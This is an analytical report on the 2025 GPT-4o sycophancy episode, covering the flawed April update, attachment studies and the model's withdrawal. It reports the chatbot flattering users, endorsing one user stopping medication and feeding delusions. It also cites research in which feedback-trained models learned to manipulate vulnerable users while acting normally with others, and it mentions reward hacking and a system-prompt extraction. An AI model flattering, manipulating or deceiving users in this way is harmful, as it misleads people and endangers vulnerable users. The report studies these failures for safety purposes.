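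If the pressure came from outside, newspapers and courts did much of what OpenAI had expected its own monitoring to do. The company could reply that it always meant institutions to take part. But a wrongful-death suit can only follow a death, so a correction that waits for one comes too late to catch the problem while its effects are small.

Even the quick reversal in April was only partial. OpenAI went back to the March version of GPT-4o, but Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, including the March one, made the chatbot too sycophantic. In response to users' complaints, OpenAI had removed the most blatant flattery but left a milder form in place.

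Critics in this group disagree about which other premises failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, doubts that OpenAI can be relied on to recognise a new problem. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, his response to the company's May 2025 account, he pointed out that OpenAI tests only for failures it has already named, so a test for sycophancy won't catch the next failure that nobody has thought of. He wanted OpenAI to brainstorm failures that might happen soon, design tests for them, and give its expert testers something close to a veto over launches.

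*AI-Induced Psychosis* disputes the premise that developers can correct the problems they find. It is part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction. It says that chatbots kept feeding users' delusions even while their makers were trying hard to stop it. But delusions are more extreme than attachment and probably much rarer. Developers may also have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

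For more capable systems, Mowshowitz's criticism implies that companies must look for failures before release rather than wait for users to find them. Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism is much bleaker, since it implies that finding a problem early is of little use if nobody knows how to remove it.

### Keep4o: the withdrawal did the harm

The campaigners who wanted GPT-4o back, and some researchers who have studied them, think attachment to the model was often a benefit and was not the problem. In their view, the harm OpenAI could most easily have avoided was removing the model without warning.

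Wu makes this case most fully, arguing that a bond with a model grows out of using it and so can't easily be separated from the model's usefulness. Of the 2,597 posts in her collection in which users wanted GPT-4o kept because of personalised help or a shared history of working with it, 63% also cited trust or a continuing relationship. A newer model may do better on every test and still not replace what such a user had built up. Wu concludes that companies should treat users' experience as evidence when deciding how to change or retire a model.

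She also compares the case with ordinary software practice. Engineers who study the interfaces between programs recommend marking a feature as obsolete, telling developers what to use instead, and removing it only later. ChatGPT's users got none of that in August 2025. Wu cites Luo and a co-author, who call the ending of a model a "dispossession" and argue that existing law and ethics do not adequately address the loss.

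Casey Newton, the journalist who writes Platformer, agrees about the withdrawal but not about the whole case. He argued there that companies should never shut off a model without warning unless it poses a risk of catastrophic harm, and that they should look for ways to keep old models online longer. But he also wrote that people had known for years that even fairly weak models can inspire overwhelming emotions, and he took reports of users' delusions seriously. A person can believe both that GPT-4o harmed some users and that OpenAI handled its removal badly.

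Wu and the campaigners accept that deployment reveals things that laboratory testing would not. But they think OpenAI misread what it saw and that its correction caused harm. Their view is complicated by the possibility that some users may have been getting worse, since each extra month of notice gave those users another month with the model. OpenAI could not easily distinguish them from the users whom a sudden removal would hurt most.

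If the campaigners are even partly right, correcting a popular assistant gets harder the longer people use it, and people might well form stronger bonds with a more capable one. A developer that counts on being able to withdraw a model would have to plan the withdrawal before the launch.

### Do the lessons apply to stronger systems?

OpenAI expects lessons from current models to apply to later ones because it expects progress to be continuous. It has compared ChatGPT's release to a Rorschach test, in which people who expected a sudden leap to powerful AI saw a danger and people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. GPT-4o has divided people in a similar way.

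Some lessons ought to apply to any model trained by similar methods. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Mowshowitz quotes Emmett Shear, a technology executive, who argued that reward signals should never come from users. Shear reasoned that a model that learns to cheat on a reward for solving maths problems will produce bad maths, but one that cheats on a reward for pleasing people will learn to manipulate them. His reasoning would apply at least as much to a more capable model.

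Users may be less able to catch the problem as models get better at answering hard questions. In April, the chatbot told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, and flattery that crude brought complaints within two days. Georgetown Law cites research in which sycophancy increased with model size, and a warning that models may give wrong answers that look right on problems too hard for people to check. If a stronger model gave a biologist convincing reasons to believe her flawed experiment was sound, she might give the answer a thumbs-up instead of complaining.

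Mowshowitz has another reason for pessimism, taken from coding models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. As models improve, developers train them on more tasks, and on tasks that are harder to make cheat-proof. In a simple version of his argument, each of *n* tasks has an independent probability *p* of accidentally rewarding bad behaviour, and the chance that at least one of them does so is

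1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 tasks and over 99% for 500. But the formula keeps *p* constant, as if developers learned nothing from experience. If they halved *p* each time they doubled *n*, the chance would stay at about 63%. So the dispute is over whether experience makes training safer faster than new capabilities make it riskier, and the GPT-4o episode alone can't settle that.

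Later training can also undo a correction. OpenAI believes that its new training signals weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that problems in AI training don't stay solved.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement treats the delusions as evidence that developers "grow" AI systems without controlling what they get, rather than arguing that small harms will become large ones. It says that chatbots encouraged the delusions while seeming to know better. Whether GPT-4o is good evidence for this lack of control depends on how careful OpenAI had been. Mowshowitz found some comfort in the company's blunders because they can be fixed. But he also quotes John Pressman, another commentator, who said that outsiders did not know whether the developers had taken all reasonable steps. If they had, that would be worse news. Adler raised a similar doubt in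 *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, asking what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

Lessons about how a company makes decisions, such as who can stop a launch and which measurements to distrust, will probably stay useful longer than lessons about how one model behaves. OpenAI could apply the lessons about decisions to a system quite unlike GPT-4o.

### The facts in dispute

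Better evidence could settle parts of the disagreement:

- How specific were the warnings that OpenAI had before March 2025? If they described people becoming dependent on a general-purpose chatbot, the company can hardly claim that only release could have revealed the problem.
- Could tests available at the time have caught the April update, or the slower growth of attachment? If they could not, OpenAI's case for learning from use is stronger, but so is the fear that some failures will always get past the tests.
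- How many people did GPT-4o harm, how many did it help, and how many of the harmed were already in trouble by the time the emails reached Altman?
- What did sudden removal do to attached users, compared with what longer use would have done to them?
- Once OpenAI had recognised the problem, did it move as fast as it could, and did GPT-5 reduce the harm or mainly the flattery that users could see?

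## Warnings and studies from May 2024 to March 2025

Gretchen Krueger said that some of the harm to ChatGPT's users was foreseen. She may have meant only that OpenAI knew what kind of harm to expect, but she could also have meant that the company knew how many people it would hurt, or that it had a duty to hold GPT-4o back. These claims need different evidence. A doctor may know that a drug makes some patients dependent without knowing whether that happens to one in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and she would want the number before deciding to stop prescribing it.

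### The system card

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, with a section titled "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". Anthropomorphization means treating a thing as if it were human. OpenAI reported that some people in early tests had used language that suggested they were forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers with early access to advanced voice mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, also thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

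OpenAI wrote that these instances "appear benign" but called for "continued investigation" of what might happen over longer periods. It wanted studies with more varied users, including some by independent academics. It warned that people who formed a relationship with the model might need other people less, which could help lonely users but might weaken healthy relationships. It also said that remembering details about users and doing tasks for them would make the model a compelling product, but that the same abilities might lead users to depend on it.

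That describes the problem fairly a year before the protests, but OpenAI was looking mainly at speech, because it thought a human-like voice might increase the risk. For text and images, it said it had found no new risks beyond those in its earlier reports on GPT-4, though the public had already been typing to GPT-4o for almost three months.

OpenAI did not set any release condition in response to the warning. It discussed emotional reliance as a possible effect on society, in the same chapter as the model's uses in medicine and science, rather than among the safety problems it had built defences against. The company trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify strangers by their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. It reported no measurement of emotional reliance and no countermeasure against it, and said only that it intended to study the subject further.

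The Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI could have blocked a release, did not cover user attachment. The closest of its four categories seems to be persuasion, which OpenAI tested by measuring whether GPT-4o's articles, audio clips and conversations changed people's political opinions. A model could be bad at changing political opinions and still have users who depended on it every day.

By August, it was too late to attach a condition to the text version. OpenAI could still have attached one to advanced voice mode, which only a limited group had then, or to later updates of the model.

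### Replika and Soulmate

Both of the testers' remarks are farewells, but in the system card OpenAI considered only the possible effects of continued use, not those of taking the model away. Companion apps had already provided some evidence about the effects of removal.

Luka markets its chatbot Replika as an "AI companion that cares", and about half of Replika's users had made their chatbot a romantic partner. In 2023, Luka removed a paid feature called erotic roleplay because of concerns that children might encounter it. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), chatbots that had previously played along now replied, "let's change the subject". *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes a user who found it "equivalent to being in love, and your partner got a damn lobotomy". After an outcry, Luka restored some of the feature for paying users, much as OpenAI later restored GPT-4o only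 to subscribers.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* treats the removal as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the participants' control that researchers can study in place of a planned trial. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard Business School working paper's finding that posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total after the update. Because Luka chose the date, it is hard to argue that the update merely coincided with a decline already under way among users. But even after this fivefold rise, more than 99% of posts were about something else, and a post about mental health doesn't establish that its writer had a disorder.

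There was also evidence that attachment could harm users while they still had access to the chatbot. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021. They found emotional dependence like that in dysfunctional human relationships, and some users had told the chatbot secrets they had never told another person. Like the #keep4o posts, these posts can't show how common the pattern was.

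How people coped when Soulmate closed depended partly on what they thought they had lost. Lai summarises Banks's finding that users who thought their companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to one app grieved as if for a death. By this logic, people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o would take the model's removal hardest.

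Anyone who knew these cases could have predicted that some people would grieve for a withdrawn chatbot. The prediction was less certain for ChatGPT because, as Lai notes, researchers knew much less about what happens when a company removes one model from a general-purpose service that keeps running.

### What OpenAI learned about its heaviest users

OpenAI carried out the further study it had promised. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, advanced voice mode prompted the work. In a live demonstration in May 2024, the new voice had become so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. The company's safety researchers joined a team at the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and one researcher described the project as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

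The collaboration produced two linked papers in March 2025, one on how people were already using ChatGPT and one on a controlled trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to analyse more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. The model answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or the chatbot had used a pet name.

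The researchers concentrated on "power users" of advanced voice mode, people who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. About 6,000 of them held most of their conversations in English. For most of the signs the researchers looked for, most of these users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

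Phang and colleagues also followed the power users over time. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives had caused the increase. They also began following people only after those people had become heavy users, so the study may have missed the weeks in which an attachment formed.

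In mid-November 2024, OpenAI surveyed users through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from a random selection of other voice mode users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey also asked whether they would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT for a while or if its "personality" changed significantly. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes in the model, the power users slightly more so.

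Nine months before OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice, it asked its users something very close to how they would react to such a removal. The respondents were volunteers, and the pop-up ran on the website although voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the answers can't show how many users in general felt that way. They were still a reason to expect trouble, and they came from users of ChatGPT rather than of a companion app.

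*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary OpenAI wrote jointly with MIT, called emotional engagement "rare in real-world usage". That may well be true of conversations, but ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would have been more than 400,000 people. The study wasn't designed to estimate the share of users who were emotionally engaged, since it followed users of one voice feature and focused on the most active.

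The summary also makes the evidence sound larger than it was. It refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", while the paper describes about 36 million automated classifications of some 3 million conversations. One conversation could be classified a dozen or more times.

OpenAI did not know the size of the problem in March 2025. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes The New York Times's conclusion that the company "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". That excuse is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because by the autumn of 2024 OpenAI had a working method for searching conversations for emotional signs while protecting privacy. It had tried the method on nearly 400,000 text and voice conversations, and could then have started tracking a random sample of all users. This might have shown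 whether a new version of the model was making the signs more common, though it would not have measured harm.

### The month-long trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They enrolled 2,539 US adults and kept the 981 who completed it. Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for finishing.

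The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of conversation. One third of participants used text, another third used a voice with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", and the rest used a voice with instructions to be "formal, composed, and efficient". Within each third, some people received a personal topic every day, such as what they were grateful for, some received an impersonal one, and some talked about whatever they liked.

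Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot (mainly craving it and feeling distress when apart from it) and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that interferes with life. To relate these to time spent, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

*Y*₄ = *a* + *bY*₀ + *βT* + (terms for voice or text, kind of conversation, age and gender).

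Here *Y*₄ is a person's score at the end of week 4, *Y*₀ is their starting score, and *T* is their daily time with the chatbot, measured in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient *β* is the difference in final score, in questionnaire points, associated with one standard deviation more daily use.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at start (standard deviation) | Difference with more daily use (*β*) | *β* as a share of the starting standard deviation |
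|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 (0.77) | +0.03 | 4% |
| Contact with people | 0–5 | 3.23 (0.92) | −0.05 | 5% |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 1.45 (0.73) | +0.10 | 14% |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 (0.35) | +0.04 | 11% |

The starting scores for dependence and problematic use come from the end of the first week, since people had to use the chatbot before they could answer. All four differences show worse outcomes for heavier users. Each is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Most participants began near the bottom of the dependence scale, and a change of a tenth of a point would leave them there.

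An average can hide a few people who fared much worse, and the trial was unlikely to find them. Participants spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT on average, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The researchers watched for extreme use and saw none. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talked with GPT-4o for hours every night, and none about the versions of the model that OpenAI released after it ended.

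Voice turned out to be less of a concern than text, at least over one month of light use. This went against what OpenAI had expected, and the warning in its system card had concentrated on voice. At equal daily time, people using the captivating voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people using text, and those using the formal voice scored 0.07 lower. The researchers also found empathy in about 47% of GPT-4o's text replies, compared with 43% of its replies in the captivating voice and 29% in the formal one.

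Comparing people at equal daily time is problematic, however, because the kind of chatbot affected how long they talked. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the captivating voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who spent six minutes a day with the voice was therefore typical of that group, while someone who spent six minutes typing was unusually keen and may have been more prone to dependence for reasons unrelated to text.

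Conversation topics also had unexpected effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03 points) but less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06). Dependence rose more steeply with time spent among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that some heavy users may come to rely on a chatbot for advice and decisions rather than comfort. If so, a company that watched only for emotional conversations would miss these users.

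### Why heavy use may not be the cause

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topics, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so those who talked most may have differed from the others to begin with. Phang and colleagues found that participants who had less contact with other people at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

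The regression adjusts for this by including the starting score, but it can't adjust for later events. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He stops seeing the friends they shared, feels lonely, and talks to ChatGPT in the evenings. By week 4 he is lonelier and uses ChatGPT more, but the break-up caused both changes. The chatbot may have made his loneliness worse, made it easier to bear, or done neither, and his questionnaire answers would not show which.

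Phang and colleagues show that combining such correlations can mislead. The least sociable people gained a little contact with others on average over the month, even though less sociable people used ChatGPT more and people who used it more lost more contact (a correlation of −0.22, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation). Their gain could be regression to the mean, since someone who fills in the first questionnaire during an unusually lonely week will probably score better a month later, whatever they do in between.

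The lack of a group without a chatbot also limits the other findings. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but saw other people slightly less. The holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Researchers could test the effect of time directly by randomly limiting how long some people may talk. The trial was a weak version of that test. The captivating voice led people to spend about 40% more time talking than text did, and they did not fare worse overall. But the difference was under two minutes a day, and any benefit of the voice itself could have hidden some harm from the extra time.

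The trial did not establish that heavy use harms people, but it gave OpenAI no reason to think heavy use was safe. Heavy users did worse, whether or not their use was the cause, and they were the people most likely to need help.

### The emails and the break reminder

The two papers came out in the same month that Sam Altman and other executives received the puzzling emails. Altman forwarded some to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. The senders felt understood by ChatGPT and also believed it was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI had anticipated the feeling of being understood in the system card, but the card's section on emotional reliance doesn't describe a chatbot that encourages grandiose beliefs, so Jason Kwon had some grounds for calling the behaviour new. However, OpenAI's researchers had found conversations about whether the AI was conscious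 when they looked at power users, which should have made the emails less of a surprise.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers thought ChatGPT could help heavy users by suggesting a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees told the reporters that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how severely some users had been affected.

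The doubts about the study's design were partly justified. It had no group without a chatbot, participants chose how long they used the chatbot, and the heaviest tenth of users was only about 98 people. The objection to the study's overall size is weaker, because 981 people is a lot for a month-long trial with daily tasks.

These are reasons to doubt that heavy use causes harm, but OpenAI did not need to be sure that it does before adding a break reminder. A reminder is easy to add, users can ignore it, and the company can quickly remove it if users find it annoying. OpenAI might also have learned whether spending less time with ChatGPT helped heavy users if it had shown reminders to a random half of those who agreed to take part, then asked both halves how they were doing. Phang and colleagues thought that users should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being, a requirement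 that would have slowed such a test but not prevented it.

In their summary of 21 March 2025, the researchers said they had done the work "to stay ahead of emerging challenges". OpenAI had looked for the problem before most of the public had heard of it, but it lost much of that advantage by not acting on what it found.

### Was there a duty to delay?

Krueger was right that OpenAI foresaw the type of harm. By August 2024, the company had described emotional reliance in print, and the Replika case had shown that changing a chatbot could cause grief. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have delayed GPT-4o in May 2024, because its testers had reported only some affectionate remarks by that summer. The lawsuits' allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety tests before the launch is a separate matter, because a few more weeks of testing would probably have revealed little about a bond that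 takes months to form.

The stronger argument is that OpenAI had a duty to prepare. Having said that the risk needed longer study, it could have decided in advance what result would make it change the model or hold back an update, and who would decide. It had such rules for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for emotional reliance, so the safety researchers had to persuade the product team to accept even a small change, using a study that the company had never agreed how to interpret.

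By March 2025, OpenAI had learned since the launch that a small group of users had intensely emotional conversations with ChatGPT, that heavy use was associated with worse outcomes, and that its chief executive was receiving strange emails. This did not prove that GPT-4o was harming people on a large scale, but it was enough to justify break reminders, regular monitoring of a random sample of users, and particular caution about any update that made the model more agreeable. The next major update, in April, made it more agreeable.

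## Why pre-release tests passed the April 2025 update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update had passed OpenAI's pre-release tests, but users began mocking the model's flattery almost at once. This is the best-documented failure of OpenAI's pre-release review, because the company published two accounts of it within days and employees later talked to reporters.

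Flattery can show in a single reply, and the review still missed it, so it would probably have missed attachment too. Changing the review to catch flattery would not have been enough to catch attachment.

### What went into the update

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They chose the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those with some users. A version that staff called HH won.

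HH combined several changes, including better use of feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. One of the changes was the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison was surprised that the company seemed not to have used the votes this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

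OpenAI has not published its signals or their weights, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes carry a share *w* of the total weight and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

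The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is more than one third. The candid reply scores 0.71 to the flattering reply's 0.69 when *w* is 30%, but 0.68 to 0.72 when *w* is 40%. A modest change in the weights therefore reverses which reply the training encourages.

Two changes that each look harmless can still cause problems together. With the same numbers, suppose engineers also add a signal for fresh information, and both replies score 0.5 on it.

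| Change | Weight of main signal | Weight of votes | Weight of freshness | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 70% | 30% | – | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Freshness only | 80% | – | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Both | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The candid reply wins after either change alone but loses after both, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have approved each of them. The reply loses even though votes never carry more than 30% of the weight. The freshness signal is unrelated to flattery and matters only because it takes weight away from the main signal.

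Besides training, ChatGPT's system prompt, a set of written instructions that users don't normally see, may have contributed to the flattery. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, and Fortune reported that his version included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI has not said how much of the flattery came from the prompt and how much from training.

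### Good results and a bad feeling

OpenAI's offline evaluations "generally looked good", but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured votes, which OpenAI had also used in training. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the test would have recorded that as an improvement. The daily return rate was a separate measure, but people may return to a model that flatters them as readily as to one that gives good advice.

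OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" and some were worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

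The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion happened outside the formal testing. But the launch is harder to defend if managers heard the word "sycophancy", because they then knew that the model might be breaking OpenAI's own Model Spec. If they heard only that the tone was odd, they had to weigh a vague impression against good figures.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests because of subjective doubts alone. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

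The users' approval did not resolve the testers' doubt. The testers suspected that the model's answers were geared too much toward pleasing users, and answers that please users will get good ratings. A company usually has good reason to trust many users over a few employees, whose taste may be unusual, but to settle this question OpenAI needed some measure of whether the praise was deserved.

OpenAI also admitted that its deployment process did not yet include its research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror a user's mood or views. A month after OpenAI and MIT published their findings on heavy users, OpenAI still did not require its staff to check new versions of the model against them.

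### Why the correction was quick

OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had HH for three or four days.

Georgetown Law collected reports that the chatbot had endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication and told another, after an hour of conversation, that they were a divine messenger. Anyone could post such replies online, where other people could immediately see what was wrong with them.

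GG, the version OpenAI restored, had been the default since late March. It was also sycophantic, but more mildly, and had not caused a comparable outcry, so complaints were a poor way to detect the problem, though they had worked well for HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG partly because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with flattery that users tire of after a week, but it would do less for a user who has stopped seeing friends and is still delighted with ChatGPT after six months.

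### Could a test for flattery have caught it?

OpenAI could probably have tested the update for sycophancy before release. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them.

A borrowed test might still have missed some of the behaviour. Much of the research that Georgetown Law describes tests whether a model agrees with a user's political opinion or accepts a false statement. A model could pass both kinds of test and still call a hopeless business plan brilliant. But HH's flattery was so blatant that even a crude purpose-built test, with say 100 bad plans and 100 good ones, ought to have shown that the model praised them alike.

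A test of average behaviour would be less likely to catch a model that flattered only some people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the update, describes experiments that trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Only some of these users, the vulnerable ones, would give a thumbs-up to harmful replies. In simulated therapy-like conversations, the model learned to identify the vulnerable users from cues in their earlier messages and behaved normally with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

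If a real model behaved that way, expert testers would see nothing wrong unless they wrote like the vulnerable 2%. An A/B test would show slightly higher approval. There is no evidence that GPT-4o singled people out like this, and HH plainly flattered almost everybody. But even before April 2025, the experiments were a reason for developers to be careful about training on votes and to test with simulated vulnerable users as well as ordinary ones.

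### Why attachment is harder to test

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study close to the kind of trial that OpenAI's review lacked. Researchers at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute made versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that varied in how "relationship-seeking" they were. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

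To adjust this, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They multiplied the vector by different numbers to vary the strength of its effect. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the model. In the earlier trial by OpenAI and MIT, researchers could not attribute differences to time spent chatting in the same way.

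After one conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people's sadness when their conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. An A/B test lasting only a few days would measure such a model when it is most likeable and before much of the attachment has formed.

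Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. An ordinary A/B test never takes the chatbot away, so it can't measure how users react to losing it. OpenAI's users faced a similar loss in August 2025, when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment and the warmest somewhat less, which would also complicate a test. Kirk and colleagues did not study flattery, but if it works in a similar way, users may have bonded more with the restrained GG than with the gushing HH. A developer that removed only the most obvious excesses could make people more attached to the model.

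These results come from short daily sessions with a different model, and the average effects were modest. Sadness at the end of a study is also not the same as emotional reliance. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks, which is some reason for concern but not evidence of damage.

Memory could also make attachment hard to test. A prepared test conversation usually starts with no history, whereas a ChatGPT user may have months of it. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats, but memory made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found it. The study's month of short chats may have been too little history for memory to matter, or memory may matter less than people assume.

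The user's situation probably matters more. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people became more dependent if they had trusted the chatbot more at the start or found it socially attractive. It also cites a study of chatbot users by Liu and colleagues that linked attachment to both greater well-being and a less clear sense of self. A tester who reads only the model's replies doesn't know what the user was like beforehand or which of these effects followed.

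Trials with recruited participants can still miss attachment. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, which *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises, participants had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They liked it less over time and did not see it as a friend. People who choose a companion app themselves have often reported the opposite. A company that tested only paid volunteers could conclude that attachment fades, because few of those volunteers would have been looking for company.

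Even if a test has the right people and enough time, researchers don't agree on what it should measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires on AI dependence with young adults' own accounts of depending on chatbots. The two did not match well, particularly where the questionnaires relied on time spent. An accountant may have ChatGPT open all day without caring about it, while a widower who talks to it for 20 minutes each night may have nobody else to talk to. This is a serious problem for a company if time is the easiest thing for it to measure.

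The change may also be too gradual for anyone to notice. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues, partly from the OpenAI and MIT trial, that people can come to prefer AI for emotional support through routine use. At the beginning and end of that trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that talking to ChatGPT caused any change in their answers. If the argument is right, though, people in the early stage of dependence may use AI for no more than five minutes a day.

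### How many users would a trial have needed?

OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose that a new version would double this to 0.30%, and that OpenAI wanted to find out by comparing a group on the new version with a group on the old one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of people in each group is then about

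*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.0015 and *p*₂ is 0.0030, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard values for that significance and power. The answer is about 15,700. In groups of that size, OpenAI would expect to find about 24 people with signs of attachment on the old version and 47 on the new one.

Both groups together would have been about 0.006% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. To detect a smaller rise, such as from 0.15% to 0.165%, OpenAI would have needed about 1.1 million people in each group, but the two groups together would still have been less than 0.5% of weekly users.

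The calculation assumes that OpenAI could tell perfectly who was attached. If its software instead caught every attached user but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 1.15% of people on the old version and 1.30% on the new one. The number of people needed in each group would rise to about 86,000, which OpenAI could easily manage. But the result would be much harder to interpret, because nearly nine in ten of the people flagged on the old version would be false alarms, and a doubling in the share of attached users would look like an increase of about an eighth. Someone in a launch meeting could easily attribute that increase to a quirk of the software.

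OpenAI had more than enough users, but it lacked a reliable measure and enough time. Major updates to GPT-4o came roughly every ten weeks, so a four-week trial would have taken up much of each cycle, and it might still have been too short. Nearly a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the evidence on AI and mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

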